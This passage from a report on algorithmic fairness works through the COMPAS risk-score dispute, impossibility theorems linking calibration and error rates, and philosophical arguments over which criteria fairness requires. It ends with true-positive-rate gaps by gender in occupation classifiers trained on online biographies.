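Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, because both kinds are in the same column of the four-cell table. Setting the two expressions for the ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

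If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their FPRs must differ. This follows from the definitions, so it applies to any classifier whose predictions are useful but imperfect. Such a classifier therefore can't satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds when base rates differ.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
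| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

The false-positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The base rates contribute a factor of 1.63 and the true-positive rates a factor of 1.38. The positive predictive values contribute a factor of 0.85, so the small departure from predictive parity narrowed the gap in false-positive rates.

If Northpointe had closed the TPR gap by giving both groups a PPV of 61% and a TPR of 62%, the FPRs would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If it had instead given both groups COMPAS's overall FPR of 32.35% and TPR of 62.6%, the PPVs would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. A higher-risk rating would then have been wrong for 33% of the Black defendants who received it and 44% of the white defendants who did, so white defendants could complain that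 the rating exaggerated their risk.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* tried to avoid the effect of base rates by using likelihood ratios (TPR divided by FPR), which were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The ratio measures how much a higher-risk rating should raise the odds of a new arrest, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds. Multiplying by the starting odds, p/(1 − p), gives final odds of 1.70 for Black defendants and 1.45 for white defendants, equivalent to the PPVs of 63% and 59%. The likelihood ratios do show that the rating was more informative about white defendants. But equal PPVs with different base rates require different likelihood ratios, so the gap reflects the same conflict between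 calibration and equal error rates.

Unequal error rates can have practical effects even when predictive parity holds. Chouldechova considers a policy with a light penalty for low-risk defendants and a heavy one for high-risk defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is then

(heavy penalty − light penalty) × difference in FPRs

If a low score led to a hypothetical penalty of one year and a high score to three years, the COMPAS rates would give Black defendants with no new arrest about five months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. If a high score instead led to help, such as a place on a treatment programme, the difference would favour the Black defendants, because they would get more of that help.

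### The theorem for scores

The identity needs a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found a similar conflict in the scores themselves, before anybody chooses one. They asked for three things:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People with a positive outcome have the same average score in every group.
- People with a negative outcome have the same average score in every group.

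The conditions on averages are versions of equal false-negative and false-positive rates for scores that run from 0 to 1.

The proof takes a few lines. If 70% of the people who score 0.7 have a positive outcome, and likewise for every other score, then adding up a group's scores gives its number of positives. The group's average score is therefore its base rate, p. Now let y be the average score of its positives and x the average score of its negatives. The group's average score is also py + (1 − p)x, so

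py + (1 − p)x = p

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

Both groups have the same x and y. If y is less than 1, dividing gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, y must be 1, and x must therefore be 0. Prediction is then perfect, since everyone with a positive outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Suppose a calibrated score averages 0.6 among rearrested defendants of each race. With ProPublica's base rates, the equation gives an average score among defendants with no new arrest of 0.42 in the Black group and 0.26 in the white group. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so judges who wrote down their own probabilities would face the same conflict.

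### How small the gaps can get

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that near-equality isn't much easier to achieve than exact equality, because a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. If rearrested defendants have the same average score in both groups, and the averages for the other defendants differ by at most 0.05, the equation implies that rearrested defendants must average at least 0.88 with the COMPAS base rates. COMPAS ratings were right for only about 65% of Black and white defendants, which is far from the accuracy such a score would need.

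Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, gives minimum sizes for the gaps when one cutoff applies to everybody. The result assumes that a given score means the same risk in both groups, with higher scores meaning higher risk. It also assumes that the ratio of people from the group with the higher base rate to people from the other group rises steadily with the score. Camp found that the COMPAS scores fit both assumptions, at least approximately.

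Under these assumptions, the group with the higher base rate has a higher FPR and a lower false-negative rate at every cutoff that splits both groups. At least one of the following must also hold, where group 1 has the higher base rate:

FNR of group 2 / FNR of group 1 ≥ p₁/p₂

FPR of group 1 / FPR of group 2 ≥ (1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)

With the published base rates, these minimums are 1.31 for the false-negative rates and 1.25 for the false-positive rates. The actual ratios at this cutoff were 1.70 and 1.91, so the gaps were larger than the theorem requires, but the theorem rules out eliminating both. Some fairness software uses 0.8 to 1.25 as the recommended range for such ratios, which comes from American discrimination law. For COMPAS, the lower of the two minimums is already at the upper limit of that range. Camp takes this as a reason to doubt that such ratios reveal unfairness, which is a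 separate argument from the arithmetic.

### Keeping part of each criterion

One compromise the theorems allow is to keep calibration and equalize only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that this is possible, but that no method does it better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions.

In an invented example, one group has a base rate of 50%, and its positives average a score of 0.7. Another has a base rate of 40%, and its positives average 0.6. If both scores are calibrated, the negatives average 0.3 and 0.27. To equalize the averages for positives, the developer picks half of the first group at random and gives each of them a score of 0.5, the group's base rate. The score is still calibrated, because half of the people picked do have a positive outcome. The first group's positives now average 0.6, but its negatives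 average 0.4. The gap between the two groups' averages for negatives has grown from 0.03 to 0.13, and half of the first group is no longer assessed individually.

A different compromise asks for calibration in the score and equal error rates only in the yes-or-no decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that these can go together even with a single cutoff for everyone. The two-group example from the start of the report, with base rates of 50% and 20% and equal error rates, shows how. Give each person a score equal to the share of positives among people in their group with the same prediction:

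| | Model predicts positive | Model predicts negative |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second group | 0.50 | 0.06 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. Applying a cutoff of 0.4 to everyone reproduces the model's decisions, so equalized odds also holds. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because people with a positive outcome still have an average score of 0.68 in the first group and 0.41 in the second.

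With a cutoff of 0.6 the scheme fails, because nobody in the second group reaches it. Reich and Vijaykumar show that, in general, the scheme requires equal error rates at which each group's PPV is at least as high as the cutoff and the share of positives among people with a negative prediction is below it. More informative data make such error rates easier to find. Using only two scores per group, as the table does, discards a lot of information, so their method searches for the most accurate calibrated scores that lead to the same decisions. It assigns some people's new scores partly at random.

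They applied this to the COMPAS scores with a cutoff of 0.54 and removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The new scores lose predictive parity and some accuracy, and they equalize error rates only at the cutoff they were built for. A developer can allow for a range of cutoffs, but that leaves fewer possible solutions and makes the scores less accurate.

Reich and Vijaykumar also tested a version of their method for equal opportunity on American survey data, where a positive outcome meant being able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills and a positive prediction meant getting a loan. The most accurate score had a TPR of 79.5% for people with more than a secondary education and 66.1% for everyone else. Their method brought both to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Requiring calibration did not increase the loss beyond that of equalizing the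 TPRs alone. However, creditworthy people in the better-educated group became less likely to get a loan. Leaving out sensitive data, a common alternative, produced lower TPRs for both groups (60.3% and 51.8%) and a larger loss for the lender.

Someone who sides with Northpointe might want exactly equal predictive values instead. As the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 showed, a single cutoff may not provide them, even on a calibrated score. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, found a way to compute the most accurate rule that gives groups the same PPV and the same false omission rate, which is the share of people with a negative prediction whose outcome is positive. For each group, the method maps every pair of these values that some rule could achieve, using chance where necessary. It then searches the edge of the area where the groups' maps overlap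 for the pair with the fewest errors, or the smallest weighted total if one kind of error is worse.

On the COMPAS data, the rule has a PPV of 64.5% and a false omission rate of 33.5% for both races. Its accuracy is 65.6%, only slightly below the 66.3% of a rule with no fairness requirement. But it flags every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more, while for white defendants the nearest ordinary cutoff is 6.

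The effect on error rates is severe. A group's base rate is an average of its PPV and false omission rate, weighted by how many people the rule flags and doesn't flag, which gives

selection rate = (base rate − false omission rate) / (PPV − false omission rate)

With ProPublica's base rates, the rule would flag about 58% of Black defendants and 19% of white defendants. The FPRs would be roughly 42% and 11%, and the TPR gap would be about twice the gap in the original ratings. Benger and Ligett also searched for the rule with equal predictive values that comes closest to equalized odds. It was 65.3% accurate, but the two groups' error rates still differed from the overall rates by an average of about 15 percentage points. It seems reasonable to tolerate small differences in predictive value, like the one between 63% and 59%, if removing them leaves error-rate gaps this large.

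### The cost of equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues' correction can equalize the COMPAS error rates if the court gives up equal predictive values. When the correction uses only the low and higher-risk labels in ProPublica's table, its most accurate result has an FPR of 38.3% and a TPR of 61.6% in both groups. To reach these rates, the court would treat a random 15% of Black defendants rated higher risk as low risk, and a random 19% of white defendants rated low risk as higher risk.

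| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, Black / white | 44.8% / 23.5% | 38.3% / 38.3% |
| TPR, Black / white | 72.0% / 52.3% | 61.6% / 61.6% |
| PPV, Black / white | 63.0% / 59.1% | 63.0% / 51.0% |
| Correct predictions, both groups together | 65.1% | 61.6% |

About 316 Black defendants would move to the low-risk group, and 199 of them would be rearrested. About 311 white defendants would move to the high-risk group, and 221 of them would not be rearrested. A court with the full scores from 1 to 10 could do better by changing the cutoffs and using the lottery only for people near them. Closing only part of the gap can also involve only a small tradeoff, as in the COMPAS test described earlier.

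Accuracy counts every error equally, but few courts would. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) instead estimated how equalizing FPRs would affect violent crime. They compared rules for deciding which Broward County defendants to detain before trial, with the number of detainees held fixed. The safest rule detains everyone above a single risk cutoff. To equalize the FPRs, a court has to raise the cutoff for Black defendants and lower it for white defendants, so it releases some people who are riskier than others it detains. They estimated that this would increase violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, and that about 14% of the detainees would be people whom the single cutoff would have released.

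This would harm the additional low-risk people detained as well as victims of crime. The estimate is for an imaginary court that follows a risk score mechanically, whereas Broward County's judges considered the score alongside other information. The figure depends on how many people the court detains and how well the score predicts violence, and a better score would reduce it. The estimate also uses rearrest to measure crime, although the police may be more likely to arrest members of one group than another for the same behaviour.

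## A coin-tossing thought experiment on unequal error rates

The theorems behind the COMPAS dispute prove that calibration and equal error rates usually conflict, but they don't settle which one is required for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness can't require equal error rates, because even a perfectly fair predictor can have different error rates for different groups.

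### Coins and rooms

In Hedden's example, each person is randomly given a biased coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly sent to room A or room B. Before the tosses, a predictor uses the number on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Heads is the positive outcome, and it is neither a benefit nor a burden.

It is hard to find anything unfair in this. The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method could be expected to do better. But suppose that chance puts 80 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 20 with a 25% chance in room A, and the reverse in room B. If the tosses match the labels, the results are:

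| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 60 | 15 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 5 | 20 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 20 | 5 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 15 | 60 |
| Base rate | 65% | 35% |
| TPR | 92% | 43% |
| FPR | 57% | 8% |
| Selection rate | 80% | 20% |
| PPV | 75% | 75% |

The score is calibrated within groups because the labels are accurate, and predictive parity holds too. But the rooms' TPRs differ by 49 percentage points, and so do their FPRs.

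Error rates can differ between the rooms even when the base rates are equal, as Hedden's own example shows. Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, and room B has 10 with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, since half the people in each get heads. The TPR is 90% in room A and 60% in room B, the FPRs are 30% and 40%, and the PPVs are 75% and 60%. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this example violates all of them except calibration within groups.

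Hardt and colleagues' correction could equalize the error rates, but it would make the predictions less accurate. In the example with 100 people per room, the most accurate correction predicts tails for a random third of the people with 75% coins in room A, and heads for a random third of those with 25% coins in room B. Both rooms then have a TPR of 62% and an FPR of 38%, and accuracy falls from 75% to 62%. The correction also gives people with identical coins different chances of a heads prediction depending on their room, which the original predictions did not. With Hedden's own numbers, it lowers accuracy in room A from 80% to 60% without improving it in room B.

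One fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it, so the argument depends on whether the coin case is fair. Somebody could object that it is only trivially fair, because the predictions have no consequences. Hedden replies that we could attach prizes to them and still find no unfairness towards either room. The argument doesn't need coins either. Suppose we have a calibrated score for something like reoffending and randomly assign the people it covers to two rooms. Past injustice may have shaped their records, and the error rates may differ between the rooms, but the score still doesn't treat anyone unfairly for being in room B.

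Hedden admits that rooms are not like races. Race has been a basis of oppression, and it influences how people behave and what their records contain. The example therefore doesn't show that any real gap is fair, and Hedden accepts that a gap may be some evidence of unfairness.

Hedden's argument is also about predictions, whereas Hardt and colleagues' correction changes decisions. Hedden would usually leave a fair predictor alone and address injustice in other ways, and suggests, for example, using different risk thresholds for different groups when making decisions. A lender achieves equal opportunity by setting such thresholds. Someone who accepts Hedden's coin argument could still want equal true-positive rates in lending, as long as they defend this as a way to make society more just and don't claim that the score was biased.

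### People far from the threshold

The error rates differ because they depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold. In Hedden's version, most of room A's coins are strongly biased and easy to predict, while all of room B's have close to a 50% chance of landing heads. The predictor applies the same rule in both rooms and makes twice as many mistakes in room B.

This is the problem of infra-marginality. Hedden credits the idea to Ian Ayres, who wrote about racial disparities in policing, and to Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who brought it into the debate about algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. On their view, a fair rule treats marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious Black person the police flag should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person they flag. Error rates can't show whether a rule does this, because they mix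 marginal cases with all the others. In the coin example, using one threshold for everybody produced a large gap in error rates, which unequal treatment removed.

A better predictor can have a larger TPR gap. In the example with 100 people per room, a predictor that guesses at random has no gap. If it reads half the labels and guesses the rest, the gap is about 25 points, and if it reads them all, the gap is 49 points. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove more generally that the closer a score gets to the best one possible, the more strongly it violates equalized odds. This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' point that accuracy makes the criterion easier to meet, because they had near-perfect prediction in mind. A predictor that could foresee every toss would have no gap, but the labels don't contain enough information for that.

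A label in Hedden's example gives everything anybody could know about a coin before the toss, while a real credit score reflects only what the lender found out. Suppose the ten coins labelled 60% in room B are really six two-headed coins and four two-tailed ones, and those labelled 40% are four two-headed and six two-tailed. Each label then gives only the average for the coins that carry it. The labels are still calibrated and the error rates are the same as before, but anyone who turned the coins over could predict every toss. If the organizers had inspected room A's coins and not room B's, the people in room B would have a legitimate complaint, and the gap in error rates would be a clue to it.

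In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher describes a similar case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva. A bank scores mortgage applicants only by postcode in order to turn away Black applicants, who mostly live in poorer areas. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated by race even though it is deliberately discriminatory. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness, so the case is not an objection to the coin argument. But the bank would turn away reliable borrowers in the poorer postcodes, and a TPR gap could reveal this when calibration didn't.

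### Long's case against equal false-positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, agrees with Hedden that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves, but argues for this by looking mainly at decisions rather than predictions. The argument starts with thresholds. A judge who detains everyone above a certain risk will sometimes detain a harmless person and sometimes release a dangerous one. If the judge simply wants to do the least expected harm, the right threshold is

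cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If detaining a harmless person is four times as bad as releasing someone who gets rearrested, the threshold is 80%.

In Long's view, a fair procedure gives these harms proper weight for everyone. It uses the same threshold for all groups if errors are equally bad for them, and different thresholds if they aren't. For instance, detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. Calibration matters because a miscalibrated score changes the effective threshold without the judge knowing. If the score overstates the risk of Black defendants, the judge will detain them at a lower real risk than white defendants. Long's thresholds don't depend on base rates, but requiring equal false-positive rates would make them do so, regardless of how bad errors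 are for each group.

Long's main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a class. Every paper deserves an A or a B. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. A B counts as a positive prediction and is a burden to the student. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs are correct in each. Two of the 20 A papers in the first section therefore get a B, a false-positive rate of 10%, and so do four of the 10 A papers in the second, a rate of 40%.

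Filbert, who wrote one of those four papers, complains that the grading was unfair to the second section. Long thinks Filbert may complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the section. A grade of B has the same 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to prefer the other one. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives people no reason to prefer being in the other group, it gives them no grounds for complaint and doesn't make the procedure unfair.

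The example is weaker than it seems. With these numbers, an A is correct 18 times out of 20 in the first section but only 6 times out of 10 in the second, so the grades aren't fully calibrated between the sections. Also, 20% is the share of Bs that are wrong, not the risk of a wrong B that someone with an A paper faced before the teacher graded it. Luck aside, A papers could get Bs four times as often in the second section for either of two reasons. The A papers there might be closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert would have got the same grade in the first section and has no complaint about the sections. Or the teacher might have treated the sections differently, in which case Filbert does have a complaint. Long's premise that Filbert has no reason to prefer the other section assumes that the teacher treated them alike, which is what Filbert doubts. The false-positive rates are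 a good reason to ask whether the teacher did, though they can't settle it.

Long also argues that requiring equal false-positive rates can lead to absurd recommendations. If a state used COMPAS to give cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, Black defendants would again have the higher false-positive rate. To equalize the rates, the state would have to raise the threshold for Black defendants, and some would lose the money while white defendants with the same risk kept it. This is a strong objection to requiring equal rates everywhere, but it doesn't apply to choosing which rate to equalize by asking whom each error harms, as Zafar and colleagues do.

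Long suggests that equal false-positive rates seem fair because people are thinking of a lottery. Suppose a caving trip is suitable only for people under six feet tall, and 150 of them want to go, but there are places for only 120. The organizers should give each of them the same 20% chance of missing out, whether they are men or women. The organizers can do this because they know who is under six feet. A judge doesn't know who will stay out of trouble, so the judge can equalize the chances of those people only by treating defendants with the same apparent risk differently.

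Long does think false-positive rates can matter indirectly. When many harmless people from one community are in jail, each additional false positive may do more damage to the community than the last, which would justify a higher threshold there. Unequal rates can also be a symptom of miscalibration. Biased policing, for example, could make COMPAS scores overstate how often Black defendants reoffend, even though the scores are calibrated for rearrest.

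### Predictions from other people's data

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept what Hedden says about coins but deny that it shows anything about people. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS has to rely on what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues think this makes a moral difference. A driver whose car insurance premium is based on their own record pays for their own behaviour, while a driver whose premium is based on the records of other people of the same age pays for what those people did.

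Viganò and colleagues appeal to a right to be treated as an individual, which several philosophers have defended. Other considerations can outweigh this right. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about a patient's race if this makes the patient more likely to survive. But on this view, any prediction based on other people's data needs a justification, such as the crimes it prevents. They suggest that the justification may succeed only if the harm from wrong predictions is proportionate across groups, and that equalized odds might make it proportionate.

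The argument depends on that last step, and they offer it only as a possibility. They don't claim to know which criterion, if any, would make the harm proportionate. Their reply therefore shows at most that Hedden hasn't ruled out equalized odds for scores like COMPAS, and a positive case for it would need a separate argument.

Fleisher doubts that the distinction helps even that much. Suppose the factory makes coins in batches whose coins share the same bias, and labels each coin using tosses of others in its batch. Society then uses the tosses to hand out something scarce and important. This still seems fair, even though the predictions rely on data about other coins. Viganò and colleagues could reply that a coin has no right to individual treatment. Hedden's version with reoffending and random rooms is harder for them to answer, because the score can come entirely from other people's records.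 Equalizing its error rates between two arbitrary rooms wouldn't make up for anyone's loss of individual treatment, so they need to explain why races are different from rooms.

Other philosophers have tried to do this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry. David Gray Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, such as an address in a wealthy area, so those who would repay a loan struggle to show it. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others. The people in room B with the uninspected coins have roughly this complaint, and it is stronger when past injustice explains why the data about a group are poor. These arguments are more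 convincing than the appeal to individual treatment. But they support making better predictions for the group, and a developer can equalize error rates without doing that.

### Objections to calibration

Hedden's example rules out all of the eleven criteria except calibration, but that doesn't show that fairness requires calibration. Hedden's separate reason for valuing it is that a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. They count a practice as unfair if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially important group and tends to leave that group worse off.

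In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service whose score is supposed to be the chance that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and staying in is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch when p is above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob and other men end up watching films they probably won't like and skipping ones they probably would. This is unfair to them, and equal error rates wouldn't necessarily fix it. Men and women could get equally many bad recommendations, but if men had about a 10% chance of liking theirs and women a 40% chance, watching one would be worth −0.8 on average to a man and −0.2 to a woman.

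Loi and Heitz's other example is a judge who decides on parole using only the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The labels come from a calibrated score with different thresholds for men and women, chosen to equalize the error rates. "High risk" then means a different chance of reoffending for each sex, so the labels aren't calibrated. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend suffer it equally often, so neither group is worse off and the labels aren't unfair.

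The judge example depends on whose harm is averaged. Loi and Heitz compare only people who would not reoffend, and they acknowledge that the result can change if everyone counts. In the two-group example at the start of the report, equal false-positive rates led to investigations of innocent people who made up 10% of one group and 16% of the other. Long would also object that a man and a woman with the same risk can get different labels. Loi and Heitz's examples show that calibration matters most when people rely on a score to make choices for themselves, but they are less convincing as a defence of unequal thresholds.

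Fleisher has a simpler counterexample to the claim that fairness requires calibration. A city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which can poison children. Treatment is cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners, and the score isn't calibrated. But nobody has a complaint, because every house gets treated. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that we don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

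Calibration may also lack what Hedden values in it. Lily Hu, in a 2025 argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that everyone belongs to many groups. A score can mean the same thing for Black and white people, and for men and women, without meaning the same thing for every other group. Only a perfect predictor's scores could mean the same thing for all of them. Calibration can also require a developer to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, a calibrated score would have to depend on the room. Hedden would accept this and give up the idea that a fair predictor must ignore groups.

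Some recent papers treat calibration as a matter of degree or propose a weaker condition. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures how far outcomes differ between groups at the same score, on the grounds that larger differences are more unfair and give decision makers more reason to treat people differently by group. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose "Spanning", which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

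### Unequal errors as evidence

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, defends the use of error rates without claiming that fairness requires them to be equal. She argues that predictive values concern what to believe about a person, while fairness is mainly about how to treat them. Whoever sets a threshold decides how many harmless people it is worth detaining to avoid releasing a dangerous one, and a court should make that trade-off the same way for Black and white defendants. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In ProPublica's data, there were about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

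Such a difference could mean that a court cares less about wrongly detaining Black defendants, but it doesn't have to. In the example with 100 coins per room, there are four false positives for every false negative in room A and the reverse in room B, although the predictor weighs both errors equally in both rooms. Hellman recognizes that base rates affect the ratio, so she treats a difference only as a sign of possible unfairness. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King take a similar position in a 2025 paper. They think fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios as initial evidence that the decision maker doesn't.

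Fleisher extends this approach to all the statistical criteria. Meeting or violating one can be evidence about whether a system is fair, but other information can weaken or outweigh that evidence. This avoids the problem of conflicting criteria, because pieces of evidence can point in different directions. It also means an auditor has to do more than check for a gap. When base rates differ, even a fair and well-calibrated score will probably have unequal error rates, so a gap alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if it is much larger than we would expect from the base rates, or if the developer ignored data that would have helped the group with more errors.

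Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects that the whole debate is about the wrong thing, because an algorithm's statistics often have little to do with what happens to people. For example, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation based on a risk score and require cash bail when the defendant was Black. An auditor who checked only the scores would have missed this, whichever fairness criterion they used.

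## Classifying biographies by occupation and the true-positive rate gap

Lenders and judges need yes-or-no predictions, but many text models must choose among dozens of categories, each with its own true-positive rate. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared these rates for women and men in predicting a person's occupation from a short biography, a task from online recruiting. Its dataset and its measure, the TPR gap, have since become a common test of gender bias in language models.

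The biographies came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each was in English and began with a name, the words "is a" and a job title. The dataset was limited to the 28 most frequent occupations and contained 397,340 biographies, from 118,400 of professors down to 1,406 of rappers. The job title in the first sentence was the recorded outcome, which the classifier had to predict from the rest of the text. Each person's gender was inferred from pronouns.

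A positive prediction here means that the classifier assigns a person to a given occupation. If a recruiter uses the classifier to find surgeons, a positive prediction benefits a surgeon, and a false negative is a surgeon the recruiter never sees.

De-Arteaga and colleagues turned the text into numbers in three ways. A "bag of words" records only which words occur. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers learned from how people use it, and the classifier receives the average of these lists across the biography. A recurrent neural network processes the words in order and learns which to weigh most heavily. The researchers trained each version with and without explicit gender words (first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr") and tested it on 99,335 biographies.

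### Gaps and the share of women

For an occupation y, the gap is

gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, woman) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, man)

A negative gap for surgeons means that the classifier misses a larger share of female surgeons than of male surgeons. The classifiers tended to recognize each gender better in occupations where it is the majority. The table gives the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

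| Text representation | With gender words | Without gender words |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Removing the gender words made the gaps smaller and barely reduced accuracy. But models could still predict gender from the remaining text better than chance. In a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where chance is 50%, a bag-of-words model was correct 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest clues. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender.

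They also swapped only the gender words in each biography. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. The classifier labelled some female rappers as models and some male paralegals as attorneys, but not after their pronouns were swapped.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, ran a similar test on four open language models. They put 470 first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation, so any difference in TPR had to come from the name. With Llama-3.1-8B, names more common among women had lower TPRs for pastors (a correlation of −0.55) and higher ones for dietitians (0.68). Given the biography of someone who writes religious books for sports fans, the model labelled the person a pastor when the name was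 Luis and a journalist when it was Alejandra.

Gender cues therefore cause some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Men and women may describe themselves differently or specialize in different parts of the same occupation. We can't tell from the size of the gap which explanation is right.

### The compounding effect

Suppose women make up a share w of an occupation. Their share of the people the classifier correctly places in it is

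w × TPR(women) / [w × TPR(women) + (1 − w) × TPR(men)]

The top line counts the women it finds and the bottom line counts everyone it finds. Dividing the women found by the men found gives a simpler version:

women per man afterwards = women per man before × TPR(women) / TPR(men)

If the gap is negative, the last fraction is below 1 and women's share falls, which widens the imbalance in occupations where women were already a minority.

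In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier with gender words recognized 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would be 11.6% of the surgeons it found.

De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated what happens when the people a classifier finds in one round become the candidates for the next, and the gender imbalance grew each time. If the true-positive rates for surgeons stayed constant, women's share would be 9.2% after two rounds and 4.4% after five. This result assumes that the classifier makes new mistakes in every round. If it read the same biographies twice, it would make the same predictions, and the second reading would remove nobody. The simulation is more realistic for a process that takes many years, in which the people recruiters find today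 get the jobs and change who works in the occupation later.

The formula also leaves out false positives, which a recruiter would see in the same list. Suppose the classifier adds 200 people who aren't surgeons to the 686 it correctly found. If 100 of them are women, women make up about 20% of the list, which is more than their share of surgeons. If 20 are women, women make up about 11% of the list. The TPR gap is 16.5 points in both cases.

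### One number for 28 gaps

Researchers usually want a single score to compare models. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used the root mean square (RMS), which squares the 28 gaps, averages the squares and takes the square root. They chose it because it gives large gaps more weight than an ordinary average does. They also reported the largest gap. Three invented sets of gaps, in percentage points, show how the possible scores differ.

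| Gaps in the 28 occupations | Average with signs | Average size | RMS | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points everywhere, half against women and half against men | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 points against women everywhere | −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 53 points against women in one occupation, none elsewhere | −1.9 | 1.9 | 10 | 53 |

The RMS is the same for all three. Only the signed average separates the first two, and it makes the first look perfect. In Romanov and colleagues' results, the RMS gap was 17.3 points with gender words, but the largest gap was 51.1. Without gender words, the figures were 11.1 and 38.5. All four scores in the table give 1,406 rappers as much weight as 118,400 professors, although TPRs for small occupations are less certain.

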